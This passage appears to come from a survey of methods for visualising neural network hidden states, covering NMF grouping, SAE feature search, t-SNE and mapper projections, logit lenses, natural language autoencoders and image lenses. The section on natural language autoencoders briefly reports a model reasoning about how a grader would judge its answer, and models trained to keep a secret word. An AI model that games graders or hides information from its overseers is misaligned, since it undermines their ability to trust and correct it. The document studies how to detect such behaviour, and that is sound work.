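In this layer, the misclassified question looks like a question about a person, so the mistake has already happened. Comparing the same rows in earlier layers could show where it began. Neuron 301 is quite active but doesn't help here because it doesn't distinguish the groups. The reader can ignore such columns, which makes the table manageable even for a large layer.

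*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) chooses the neurons automatically. It studies InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million pictures. For each picture, it takes the highest activation in every channel, then marks channels from the most active down until they account for 3% of the layer's total. The channels marked most often for pictures of a class are the ones that matter most for that class.

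They also estimate which channels in one layer feed which channels in the next. A channel's activation is a sum of contributions from all the channels in the previous layer, so for each picture they record the five largest contributions and count these too. They then use PageRank, an algorithm that scores the nodes of a network by their connections, to pick out the most important channels and links. The result for each class is a diagram in which every channel appears as a picture of what activates it most.

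The diagram for the tench, a fish, contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training pictures and found that most showed someone holding the fish. For comparison, they checked the diagram for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and found no people detectors. Someone reading a heatmap of thousands of channels would be very unlikely to discover this link between tench and people.

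High activation doesn't prove that the classifier needs the hands, though. Five channels turned up in many classes and responded to irrelevant things, in one case the frame of the picture. The researchers removed these channels and redrew all the diagrams. For the tench, the obvious test would be to switch off the people detectors and see whether the network still recognised the fish.

### Replacing units with a few groups

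In RNNVis, every unit belongs to exactly one cluster, which doesn't suit a unit that takes part in several patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets groups overlap. It approximates a table of activations X, with a row for each unit and a column for each word, as a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ G S

G contains the weight of each unit in each group, and S contains the strength of each group at each word. No entry in either table can be negative. This invented layer of four units needs two groups:

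| Unit | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Weight in group A | Weight in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

| Group | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each activation is the unit's weight in A times the strength of A, plus its weight in B times the strength of B. For unit 2 at word 4, this is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Unit 2 belongs to both groups, so a reader couldn't tell from its row alone that its activations at words 2 and 3 have different causes.

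A heatmap of the second table has two rows instead of four. With 4,096 units, 1,000 words and six groups, grouping reduces about 4.1 million numbers to about 31,000. The reader can colour the text by each of the six groups and then look up which units belong to a group.

To find the two tables, software starts with random positive numbers and adjusts them to reduce the error. *COCKATIEL* (2023), which factorises the last layer of text classifiers to find the concepts behind a decision, measures this error as half the sum of the squared differences between X and the product of the two tables. A common method multiplies each entry by a positive factor, above or below 1, at every step, so entries can't become negative. Without negative entries, groups can only add to each other, never cancel, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason they are easier to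 interpret.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) made the approach well known for image classifiers. According to Hohman and colleagues, it groups the neurons within each layer and then looks for compatible groups in other layers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to a chess program whose layers have 256 channels for each of the 64 squares. Each group produces one coloured chessboard, so a reader looks at a few boards instead of 256.

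*TASTY* (2023) shows the activations of CodeBERT, a language model for program code, on a short Java program. It groups the units using a method by Jay Alammar, who wrote the Ecco library for inspecting language models. A few groups bring out broad features of the text, and more groups bring out finer ones.

#### What the groups depend on

The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and even then the answer may not be unique. *TASTY* warns that repeated runs can give quite different results. Suppose two units have activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) at three words. One solution makes each unit its own group, and both groups are active at every word. In another, group A has weights (3, 1) and group B has weights (1, 3). Only A is active at the first word, only B at the last, and both are at half strength in the middle. Both solutions have zero error, so the researcher can't tell from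 the data which is right. Running the software several times and keeping only the groups that recur would be a sensible precaution.

Squared error also gives outliers a lot of influence. In LLaMA2-7B's hidden state, one activation of 2,600 counts over 4,000 times as much as 40,000 activations of 0.2 combined. The first group in a factorisation would fit the massive activations unless someone removed them or rescaled the data.

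Ordinary NMF can't represent negative activations. Semi-NMF, a variant, allows negative weights in G but keeps the strengths in S non-negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2026) applies it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Each resulting group combines a few neurons that are active together. Multiplying a group's weights by the MLP's output table gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream, so one can strengthen that direction and observe how the model's text changes.

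Shafran and colleagues report that their groups did better than SAE features in such tests. They also found that related features reuse some of the same combinations of neurons. Groups suit anyone who wants to keep track of the original neurons, because an SAE feature is defined by a separate network's weights. But a factorisation with fewer groups than units can't separate all the features of a layer in superposition.

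### Searching for a feature by name

SAEs, by contrast, produce a list of features that is longer than the original state. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets users search such a list by typing a concept. It uses SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. Each SAE turns a hidden state of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, which makes about 426,000 features across the model's 26 layers.

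ConceptViz searches short descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had already written from each feature's top-activating examples. It uses an embedding model to convert the descriptions and the user's query into vectors, then measures how similar each description is to the query. To suggest a layer, it counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches come from each layer. It ranks the layers on each count and lists those with the lowest average rank first. For example, a layer that ranks first, third and second has an average rank of 2.

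The user then sees the chosen layer's features as points on a plane, with the best matches highlighted. Features with similar descriptions are close together. Clicking on a feature brings up example texts, and the user can test it on new text or strengthen it while the model writes.

One demonstration shows why a feature's description needs checking. A search for "plant" led to feature 983 in layer 4, described as references to plants and related topics. ConceptViz compares each example's activation with how well its text fits the description. One example had a high activation but a poor fit because it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds partly to the word itself. Strengthening the feature still made the model write more about vegetation when it continued a sentence about a garden.

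This check can catch a feature whose description is too broad or too narrow, but only after the search has found it. If GPT-4o-mini described a plant feature as "words in long sentences", a search for plants would miss it. Descriptions often predict little of what a feature does, so searches could miss many features this way. Entering several sentences about plants and listing the features that respond to all of them would avoid relying on the descriptions. Similarly, once a user has entered a text, ConceptViz suggests other features that are active on the same words.

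Li, Wen and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students who had worked on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. The students rated every part of the tool above 4 out of 5 on average. Some found that relevant and irrelevant features weren't far enough apart on the plane, and one said it could take several attempts to learn anything useful from strengthening a feature.

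The ratings show that people with some background can use the tool and like it. The study had no comparison tool, and the published results omit how many participants found a suitable feature for "negative emotions" and how long they took. Giving a second group the same task with a plain searchable list of descriptions would show whether the map and the other views help.

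## What is gained and lost by summarising the whole state?

A reader who doesn't need to see individual units can replace each hidden state with a single summary, usually a point on a map. More recent methods instead turn the state into a word, a written description or a picture.

### One point for each state

A projection turns a hidden state of D numbers into one point on a plane. The point takes up the same space whether D is 100 or 4,096. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* that projections handle many dimensions much better than parallel coordinates do. But the map eventually becomes cluttered as the number of states grows. A review of 200 words has 200 hidden states, so 100 such reviews make 20,000 points.

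The map doesn't show individual units, because its axes don't normally correspond to single units. It can also distort distances. If four hidden states each have a different unit at 1 and every other unit at 0, all six pairs are the same distance apart, 1.41. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far from each other. Placing the four states at the corners of a square with sides of 1.41 makes the diagonals 2, so two of the pairs look further apart than they are. The distortion would be much worse with a hundred such states.

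Each projection method gets different distances wrong. PCA finds the two directions in which the states vary most and ignores all the others, so two states that differ only in a third direction land on the same spot. t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It gives each pair of states a probability p, which is high if they are close and falls quickly with distance. It also gives each pair of points on the map a probability q, based on their distance there, and then moves the points to reduce

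C = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all pairs. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) gives the name of this quantity, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The formula treats the two kinds of mistake very differently. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map puts the points too far apart, with q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the total. If a pair has p = 0.01 but the map puts the points too close, with q = 0.1, the pair adds −0.02. The second mistake is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for true neighbours. The formula therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together, but constrains the distance between two separate groups much less. The sizes of the groups are also unreliable, and a different random start can rearrange them. *Embedding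 Projector* (2016), which presents a web tool for making such maps, describes t-SNE as often preserving "some local structure", and a much stronger claim would be hard to support.

Rauber and colleagues tested what a map can show about training. Their network had four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into ten classes. They projected the last hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images and coloured each point by its digit. To measure how well the colours separated, they counted how many of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map shared its digit.

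The digits formed clear groups after training, but in the map of the untrained network, with random weights, 83.78% of neighbours already shared the same digit. In a map of the raw pixels, the figure was 89.12%. Random weights tend to produce similar activations for similar images, so the untrained network's map probably reflected the images more than the network. Clear groups are therefore weak evidence of learning without a map of the untrained network for comparison.

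Utrecht University's page about this work has another MNIST map, in which each image leaves a trail as training proceeds. The trails fan out from a centre with no visible groups because, according to the page, the network could not separate the classes early on. That is hard to reconcile with the 83.78% if the networks were similar. The early states may only look mixed because they share a map with the later ones and so have little room.

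### Following a text across the map

Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, use projections to track a recurrent network's hidden states as it processes text. Their first example is an LSTM with 100 units that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. They took 100 reviews and plotted the hidden state after every word on one t-SNE map. Each point's colour shows the prediction the network would make if the review stopped at that word, from pink for negative through grey to blue for positive.

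The points seemed to form a continuous surface that changed gradually from pink to blue. Neighbouring points would tend to have similar colours anyway, because t-SNE puts nearly identical states together and the network, which computes its prediction from a weighted sum of the hidden state, gives them nearly identical predictions. But the map could have had many separate pink and blue clusters, so the gradual change suggests that sentiment accounts for much of the difference between states.

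When a user selects a review, the tool draws a path through its points in order. One positive review contained many negative words, and its path jumped between the pink and blue regions before settling in the blue near the end. In another review, the path jumped to strongly positive at the name of an actress, Kristy Swanson, although nothing up to that point was favourable. The network seems to have wrongly learned to associate her name with good reviews. A third review was negative, but the network classified it as positive because the last part praised a different film.

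Readers could have found all three without the map, because the tool also colours the words of the review by the same predictions. The path also shows which other states are nearby, but it can mislead because a long line looks like a large change in the hidden state. Garcia and colleagues point out a pink line that suggests a big jump and a blue line for which the true distance is larger. They added a bar chart of the distances between successive hidden states, calculated from all 100 units, so users don't have to judge those distances from the map.

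Their second example is a network that sorts Reuters news articles into five classes: grain, crude oil, currency trading, acquisitions and earnings. The network was 93% accurate overall but put most of the grain and oil articles in the currency class. With five classes, the map has a new problem, because one colour per point can show the most likely class but not the probability of each.

Garcia and colleagues show all five class probabilities in a heatmap with a row for each class and a column for each word. A stronger colour means a higher probability. In one article about earnings, the five rows look alike until the 15th word, then the earnings row gets stronger, and little changes after the 20th. In another article, the five rows are similar from beginning to end, so the network never had much evidence for its answer.

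This heatmap avoids nearly every problem of a state heatmap. Five rows fit on any screen. Each row has a name, so a reader knows what a strong colour means. All the values are probabilities between 0 and 1, so outliers are not a problem. Readers are also unlikely to think that grain and crude oil are related just because their rows are adjacent. Colour is still imprecise, but the reader mostly wants to know which row is strongest and when that changes.

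It works because the network has few outputs. A network that predicts the next word would need a row for every word in its vocabulary, which is usually far more rows than it has units.

### When an overview shows nothing

Strobelt and colleagues had much less success with projections. While developing LSTMVis, they tried starting from an overview of the whole dataset, but they report that summary statistics and projections of the hidden states did little to reveal interpretable patterns in large datasets. They mention this only briefly and give no example.

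The obvious explanation is the difference in task. When a network classifies reviews, its final hidden state needs to represent little more than how positive the review is, and two dimensions are plenty for that. A language model's hidden state has to represent many properties at once, and just ten independent yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. A two-dimensional map can't keep all the states that share one property together without separating states that share another.

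But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Strobelt and colleagues also made a projection of a language model that worked. This was the plot that separated noun phrases from verb phrases, a PCA of the units' on-off patterns. Unlike the failed overviews, it included only the patterns for annotated phrases, not the states at every word, and they knew which property to colour by.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) give further evidence that a projection can fail on a large dataset even when the network is a classifier. They collected 300,000 activation vectors from InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Each vector contains every channel's activation at one randomly chosen position in a photograph. PCA of all 300,000 vectors from one layer showed no groups or branches.

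They then summarised the vectors as a graph, using a method called mapper:

1. Calculate the length of every vector.
2. Divide the range of lengths into 70 intervals, each overlapping the next.
3. Within each interval, group the vectors that are close together in the original space.
4. Draw each group as a dot, and connect two dots if their groups share a vector.

Groups can share vectors because the intervals overlap. If one interval runs from 10 to 14 and the next from 13 to 17, a vector of length 13.5 is in both and connects a group in the first to a group in the second. The method groups the vectors without first fitting them onto a plane, so it avoids the distortion of a map.

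In one layer, the graph forked at a node representing 381 vectors, and the three most common labels of their photographs were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". One branch contained parts of photographs with animal legs, and the other contained human faces, often from photographs whose labels had nothing to do with people. On t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same layer, the vectors from this fork were scattered across the whole map.

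Rathore and colleagues checked the fork by applying PCA to about 86,000 vectors from the same neighbourhood. This time the vectors from the fork formed visible clusters, and they concluded that the fork was real. The check is weaker than it sounds, because the method had chosen these vectors for forming tight groups, so they were likely to stand out from their neighbours. A better test would be to run new photographs through the network and check whether legs and faces still fall on different branches. The graph also depends on the overlap between intervals and on how close vectors must be to form a group. The public version of the tool has six combinations of these settings, and a convincing fork ought to appear in several of them.

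Even so, the two PCA plots are informative because the network and the method are the same in both. Only the choice of vectors changed, and that was enough to make a hidden pattern visible. The table compares this with the other projections:

| Projection | What the network predicts | Points on the map | What was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, reviews | 2 classes | Every state in 100 reviews | Gradual change from negative to positive |
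| Garcia and colleagues, news | 5 classes | Every state in 500 articles | Separate regions for the three largest predicted classes |
| Rauber and colleagues, digits | 10 classes | 2,000 images | Clear groups |
| Rathore and colleagues, whole layer | 1,000 classes | 300,000 vectors | No groups or branches |
| Rathore and colleagues, part of the layer | 1,000 classes | 86,000 vectors | The fork |
| Strobelt and colleagues, phrases | The next word | Annotated phrases | Noun and verb phrases largely separate |

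Maps with fewer classes are clearer, but they also have fewer points, so we can't tell the two effects apart using the table. A direct test would be to train two LSTMs of the same size on the same reviews, one to classify them and one to predict the next word, and to project the same number of states from each. For now, it seems most likely that the task matters, but that choosing states and colours carefully can make up for much of the difference. To make that choice, the reader must already have a question, and an overview was supposed to help them find one.

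### Following units through training

The points of a map can also represent individual units. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Mudrik and colleagues, 2024) uses such a map to follow recurrent networks during training. Each point represents one unit at one time step after a given epoch (one pass through the training data). A network with 20 units, 600 time steps and 200 epochs therefore has 2.4 million possible points, and Xie and colleagues had to sample the time steps and epochs to save memory.

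To place the points, the method first records each unit's activations for a set of inputs and rescales them to have the same mean and spread. It then compares different units at the same step and epoch, and each unit with itself at other steps and epochs. All other pairs get a similarity of zero. The result is a network of links, and the method models a random walk along it that is more likely to follow links between similar points. If walks from two points tend to end up in the same places, the points go close together on the map.

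The 20-unit LSTM classified the direction of a monkey's arm movement from recordings of its brain cells. On the map, the units split into distinct branches at late time steps in late epochs. The projection methods PCA, t-SNE and Isomap didn't show this split. The new map also changed more smoothly from step to step than the t-SNE map, but this is no evidence in its favour, because the new method links each unit to itself over time, while the other methods received the same activations without those links.

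Xie and colleagues got better evidence from the units themselves. They tracked over training how much each unit's position varied between time steps, which gave groups of 8 and 12 units, and then built a separate network from each group. The 8-unit network classified movements better on both the training data and new data, although it was smaller. So the map showed a difference that mattered for the task, at least in this network. A comparison with random groups of 8 would show how unusual the result is.

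This map doesn't solve the problem of a large state, because every extra unit adds a point for each step and epoch. The networks in the paper had 20 and 30 units, which a state heatmap could easily show for a single epoch, so the map's advantage is in comparing hundreds of epochs.

### Describing a state by its prediction

Readers can't interpret a point on a map until somebody colours or labels it. One way to give a hidden state a readable label is to show what the model predicts from it. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich, 2019) does this for an LSTM that predicts the next word, with two layers of 300 units and a vocabulary of 14,787 words.

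The LSTM computes several vectors at each step, including its gates, its cell state and its output. For each kind of vector, Sawatzky and colleagues train a separate linear classifier to predict the next word from that vector alone. Their tool summarises a vector's three hundred activations by showing the few most likely words as small bars next to a coloured rectangle. The rectangle's colour stands for the most likely part of speech, such as green for nouns and purple for verbs. The colour is strong if most of the probability is on one part of speech and fades towards white if the probability is spread over several.

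In one example, the network reads the sentence "we stand in solidarity," she emphasized. After "she", it predicts a verb. The cell state at this step is the sum of two vectors, what remains of the old cell state and the new content. The rectangle for the old content is pale green, for a noun, and the one for the new content is purple, for a verb. The rectangle for their sum is also purple, so the new content seems to have changed the prediction. A heatmap of the same vectors would show which units changed, but not that the change was from nouns to verbs.

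The words reveal much more about some vectors than others. The network had a perplexity of 66.5, and the classifier for the second layer's output had one of 70. The closeness of the two scores is reassuring but expected, because the network predicts from the same vector in almost the same way. The classifiers for the second layer's cell state and for the old content in it did worse by several orders of magnitude.

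Sawatzky and colleagues explain that the cell state stores information for later that the output gate has not yet selected. This is plausible but may not fully explain the result. A classifier that ignored its input and gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787. If "several orders of magnitude" means three or more, these classifiers did worse than that, so some of the error must come from the classifiers and not from a lack of information. Either way, a reader learns little from the method about cell states, the vectors in which Karpathy and colleagues found their most readable units.

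#### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same idea to transformers without training any classifiers. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. A transformer ends with a table of weights that turns the last layer's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every word. The logit lens applies this table to the hidden states of earlier layers:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(U · norm(h_l))

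Here U is the table, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is worth trying because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so earlier states might already be in a form that works with U.

The usual display is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Each square contains the most likely next word, and its colour shows the probability or score. Here is an invented example for the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", without the colours:

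| Layer | Tower | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | bridge | the | the |
| 20 | was | a | France |
| 30 | is | located | Paris |

This is also a heatmap, but its contents are readable. A model with 32 layers needs 32 rows, each about 34 pixels high on a screen 1,080 pixels high, which is enough to fit a word. The order of the rows also matters, because each layer works on the result of the one before. In the last column, the prediction changes from a common word to a country and then to a city.

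The grid can mislead when an early layer represents information in a form that U can't decode. A meaningless word in row 10 may mean that the layer hasn't computed anything useful yet, or only that U can't decode what it has computed. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer, so that its predictions match the model's final ones. However, a trained correction could learn to make a prediction from information that the model itself doesn't use until later. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged derivatives to estimate how a state would change on its way to the final layer.

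All these lenses describe a state in single words, usually words the model might write next. If a state records that a quotation is open, this may have little effect on the next ten words, so the grid is unlikely to show it, but colouring the tokens by the right unit's activation would.

### Turning a state into a description

Other researchers train language models to describe hidden states in sentences. Some of these models, called activation oracles, answer questions about a state. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that the oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know from the original text.

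A natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, needs no prepared questions. It consists of two language models. The first, V, receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the goal of training as

maximise cos(R(V(h)), h)

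The cosine is 1 when the rebuilt vector points in the same direction as the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features.

Anthropic already uses NLAs to check its Claude models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. A reader could not learn this from a heatmap of units.

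It is hard to know whether to believe a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* notes that users mostly judge a description by how well R can rebuild the state from it. But that score applies to the whole description, while a reader usually cares about one claim. Suppose the description reads "a private letter from the 1850s, written by a sailor". If the first part is enough to rebuild most of the vector, the score will be high even if the writer was not a sailor. The two models could also develop a code in which R has learned to read "sailor" as something else. False claims are common. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the original NLAs made them about the text they were describing, and that the rate did not fall with training.

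#### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing tested descriptions of hidden states from Qwen3-8B, an open model. In one set of tests, they asked the model to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It answered either from the text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states. For nearly every wording of the question, it did better with the descriptions, so the NLA brought out information the model couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a reader who only wants to know the period of a book can more easily ask that model.

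Another test measured how well the NLA's descriptions revealed the reason for a wrong answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose wrongly, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked again to see whether the answer changed. A language model then read the NLA's description and judged whether the mark had influenced the answer. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving, and none of the changes to the NLA helped much. Bazzani and Mossing cite similar work in which NLAs and other methods for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

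A description may be correct that the model detected the mark, but showing that the mark changed the answer requires knowing what the model would have answered without it. Heatmaps have the same limitation, because a coloured unit shows only that the unit was active, and testing whether it affected the answer takes an intervention.

More training can make descriptions less useful. Scores for the period of a book and for mentioning the right method in a maths problem rose and then fell, while the rebuilt states kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that repeating the original text word for word would be a good way to rebuild a state, although it would tell the reader nothing new. As training continues, details of the text's wording may replace more interesting ones.

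A short final training phase, in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, reduced the number of false claims. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague, presumably because a vague claim is seldom false.

Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. The effect was much like averaging rows in a heatmap. In models trained to keep a word secret, the word was readable mainly at the start of the answer, and averaging over more tokens hid it. When a model was making up facts, the signs were present throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage.

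### Turning a state into a picture

Some models can produce both text and images, so they can draw a hidden state without a second model being trained. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) do this with a method called the V-LENS in *The Elephant in the Question*. They ask a model, for example, "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" They then take the hidden state at "animal" and put it in place of the state for "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model draws an elephant, although its answer to the question is just "Africa".

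The state usually comes from a different layer than the one where it goes in, so they have to adjust it first:

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖

Here x is the original state minus the average state of its own layer. D rescales each dimension to its normal spread in the new layer. Dividing by the length and multiplying by s_R gives the result a typical size. μ_R is the new layer's average. Leaving out either average greatly reduced the number of correct pictures in two of the three models tested.

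Pictures are easy to believe, so controls are especially important. If the model always drew an elephant for "animal", we would learn nothing about the question from its picture. Braun and colleagues used pairs of questions whose descriptions ended with the same word. In one pair the word was "trunk", and the right pictures were an elephant and a tree. A pair counted as correct only if both pictures were right. The best of four models got 8 of 30 pairs right and the worst got 2, which was not significantly better than chance. Words with two meanings were easier. With "seal", for example, the model had to draw the animal in one place and the wax stamp in the other. Three of the models got both meanings right for 15 of 20 words, about twice the rate expected by chance.

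On one set of questions like the one about the elephant, the pictures showed the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time. On another set of new questions, the average over three models was 33%, compared with 3% for drawing the word without its hidden state. The text-based lenses did poorly, placing the object among their ten most likely words at the same position and layer for at most 4 questions per model.

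The pictures also depend on the layer. Just before the answer, the model Show-o2 drew the object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 but for none at layer 27. The lens still worked at layer 27, because Show-o2 could draw the same objects there when a sentence named them. By that layer, the model may have shifted from representing the elephant to representing Africa. But Braun and colleagues warn that a missing picture doesn't prove that the information is missing from the state.

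To find out whether the pictured content affects answers, they trained two models to draw the right picture from a hidden state and then asked them about it. One story puts white bread in a toaster, and the question is whether the bread is now white or brown. As a control, they also trained the models with wrong pictures. These are the percentages of correct text answers:

| Model | Before training | After wrong pictures | After right pictures |
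|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 49.6 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 50.8 |

In Show-o2, only the right pictures helped, which suggests that their content mattered. In HunyuanImage-3.0, wrong pictures produced most of the same improvement, so much of it must have another cause. The questions were about the stories that the researchers had used for training, and Show-o2's results varied considerably between runs.

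The researchers also copied the trained hidden states for the subject of a story into the original Show-o2. On a second set of 56 stories, correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. This shows that the states influence the answer, but the copying replaced every number in them, including whatever the picture leaves out. A reader can't tell from a picture of brown toast which part of the state changed the answer, or which units held it.
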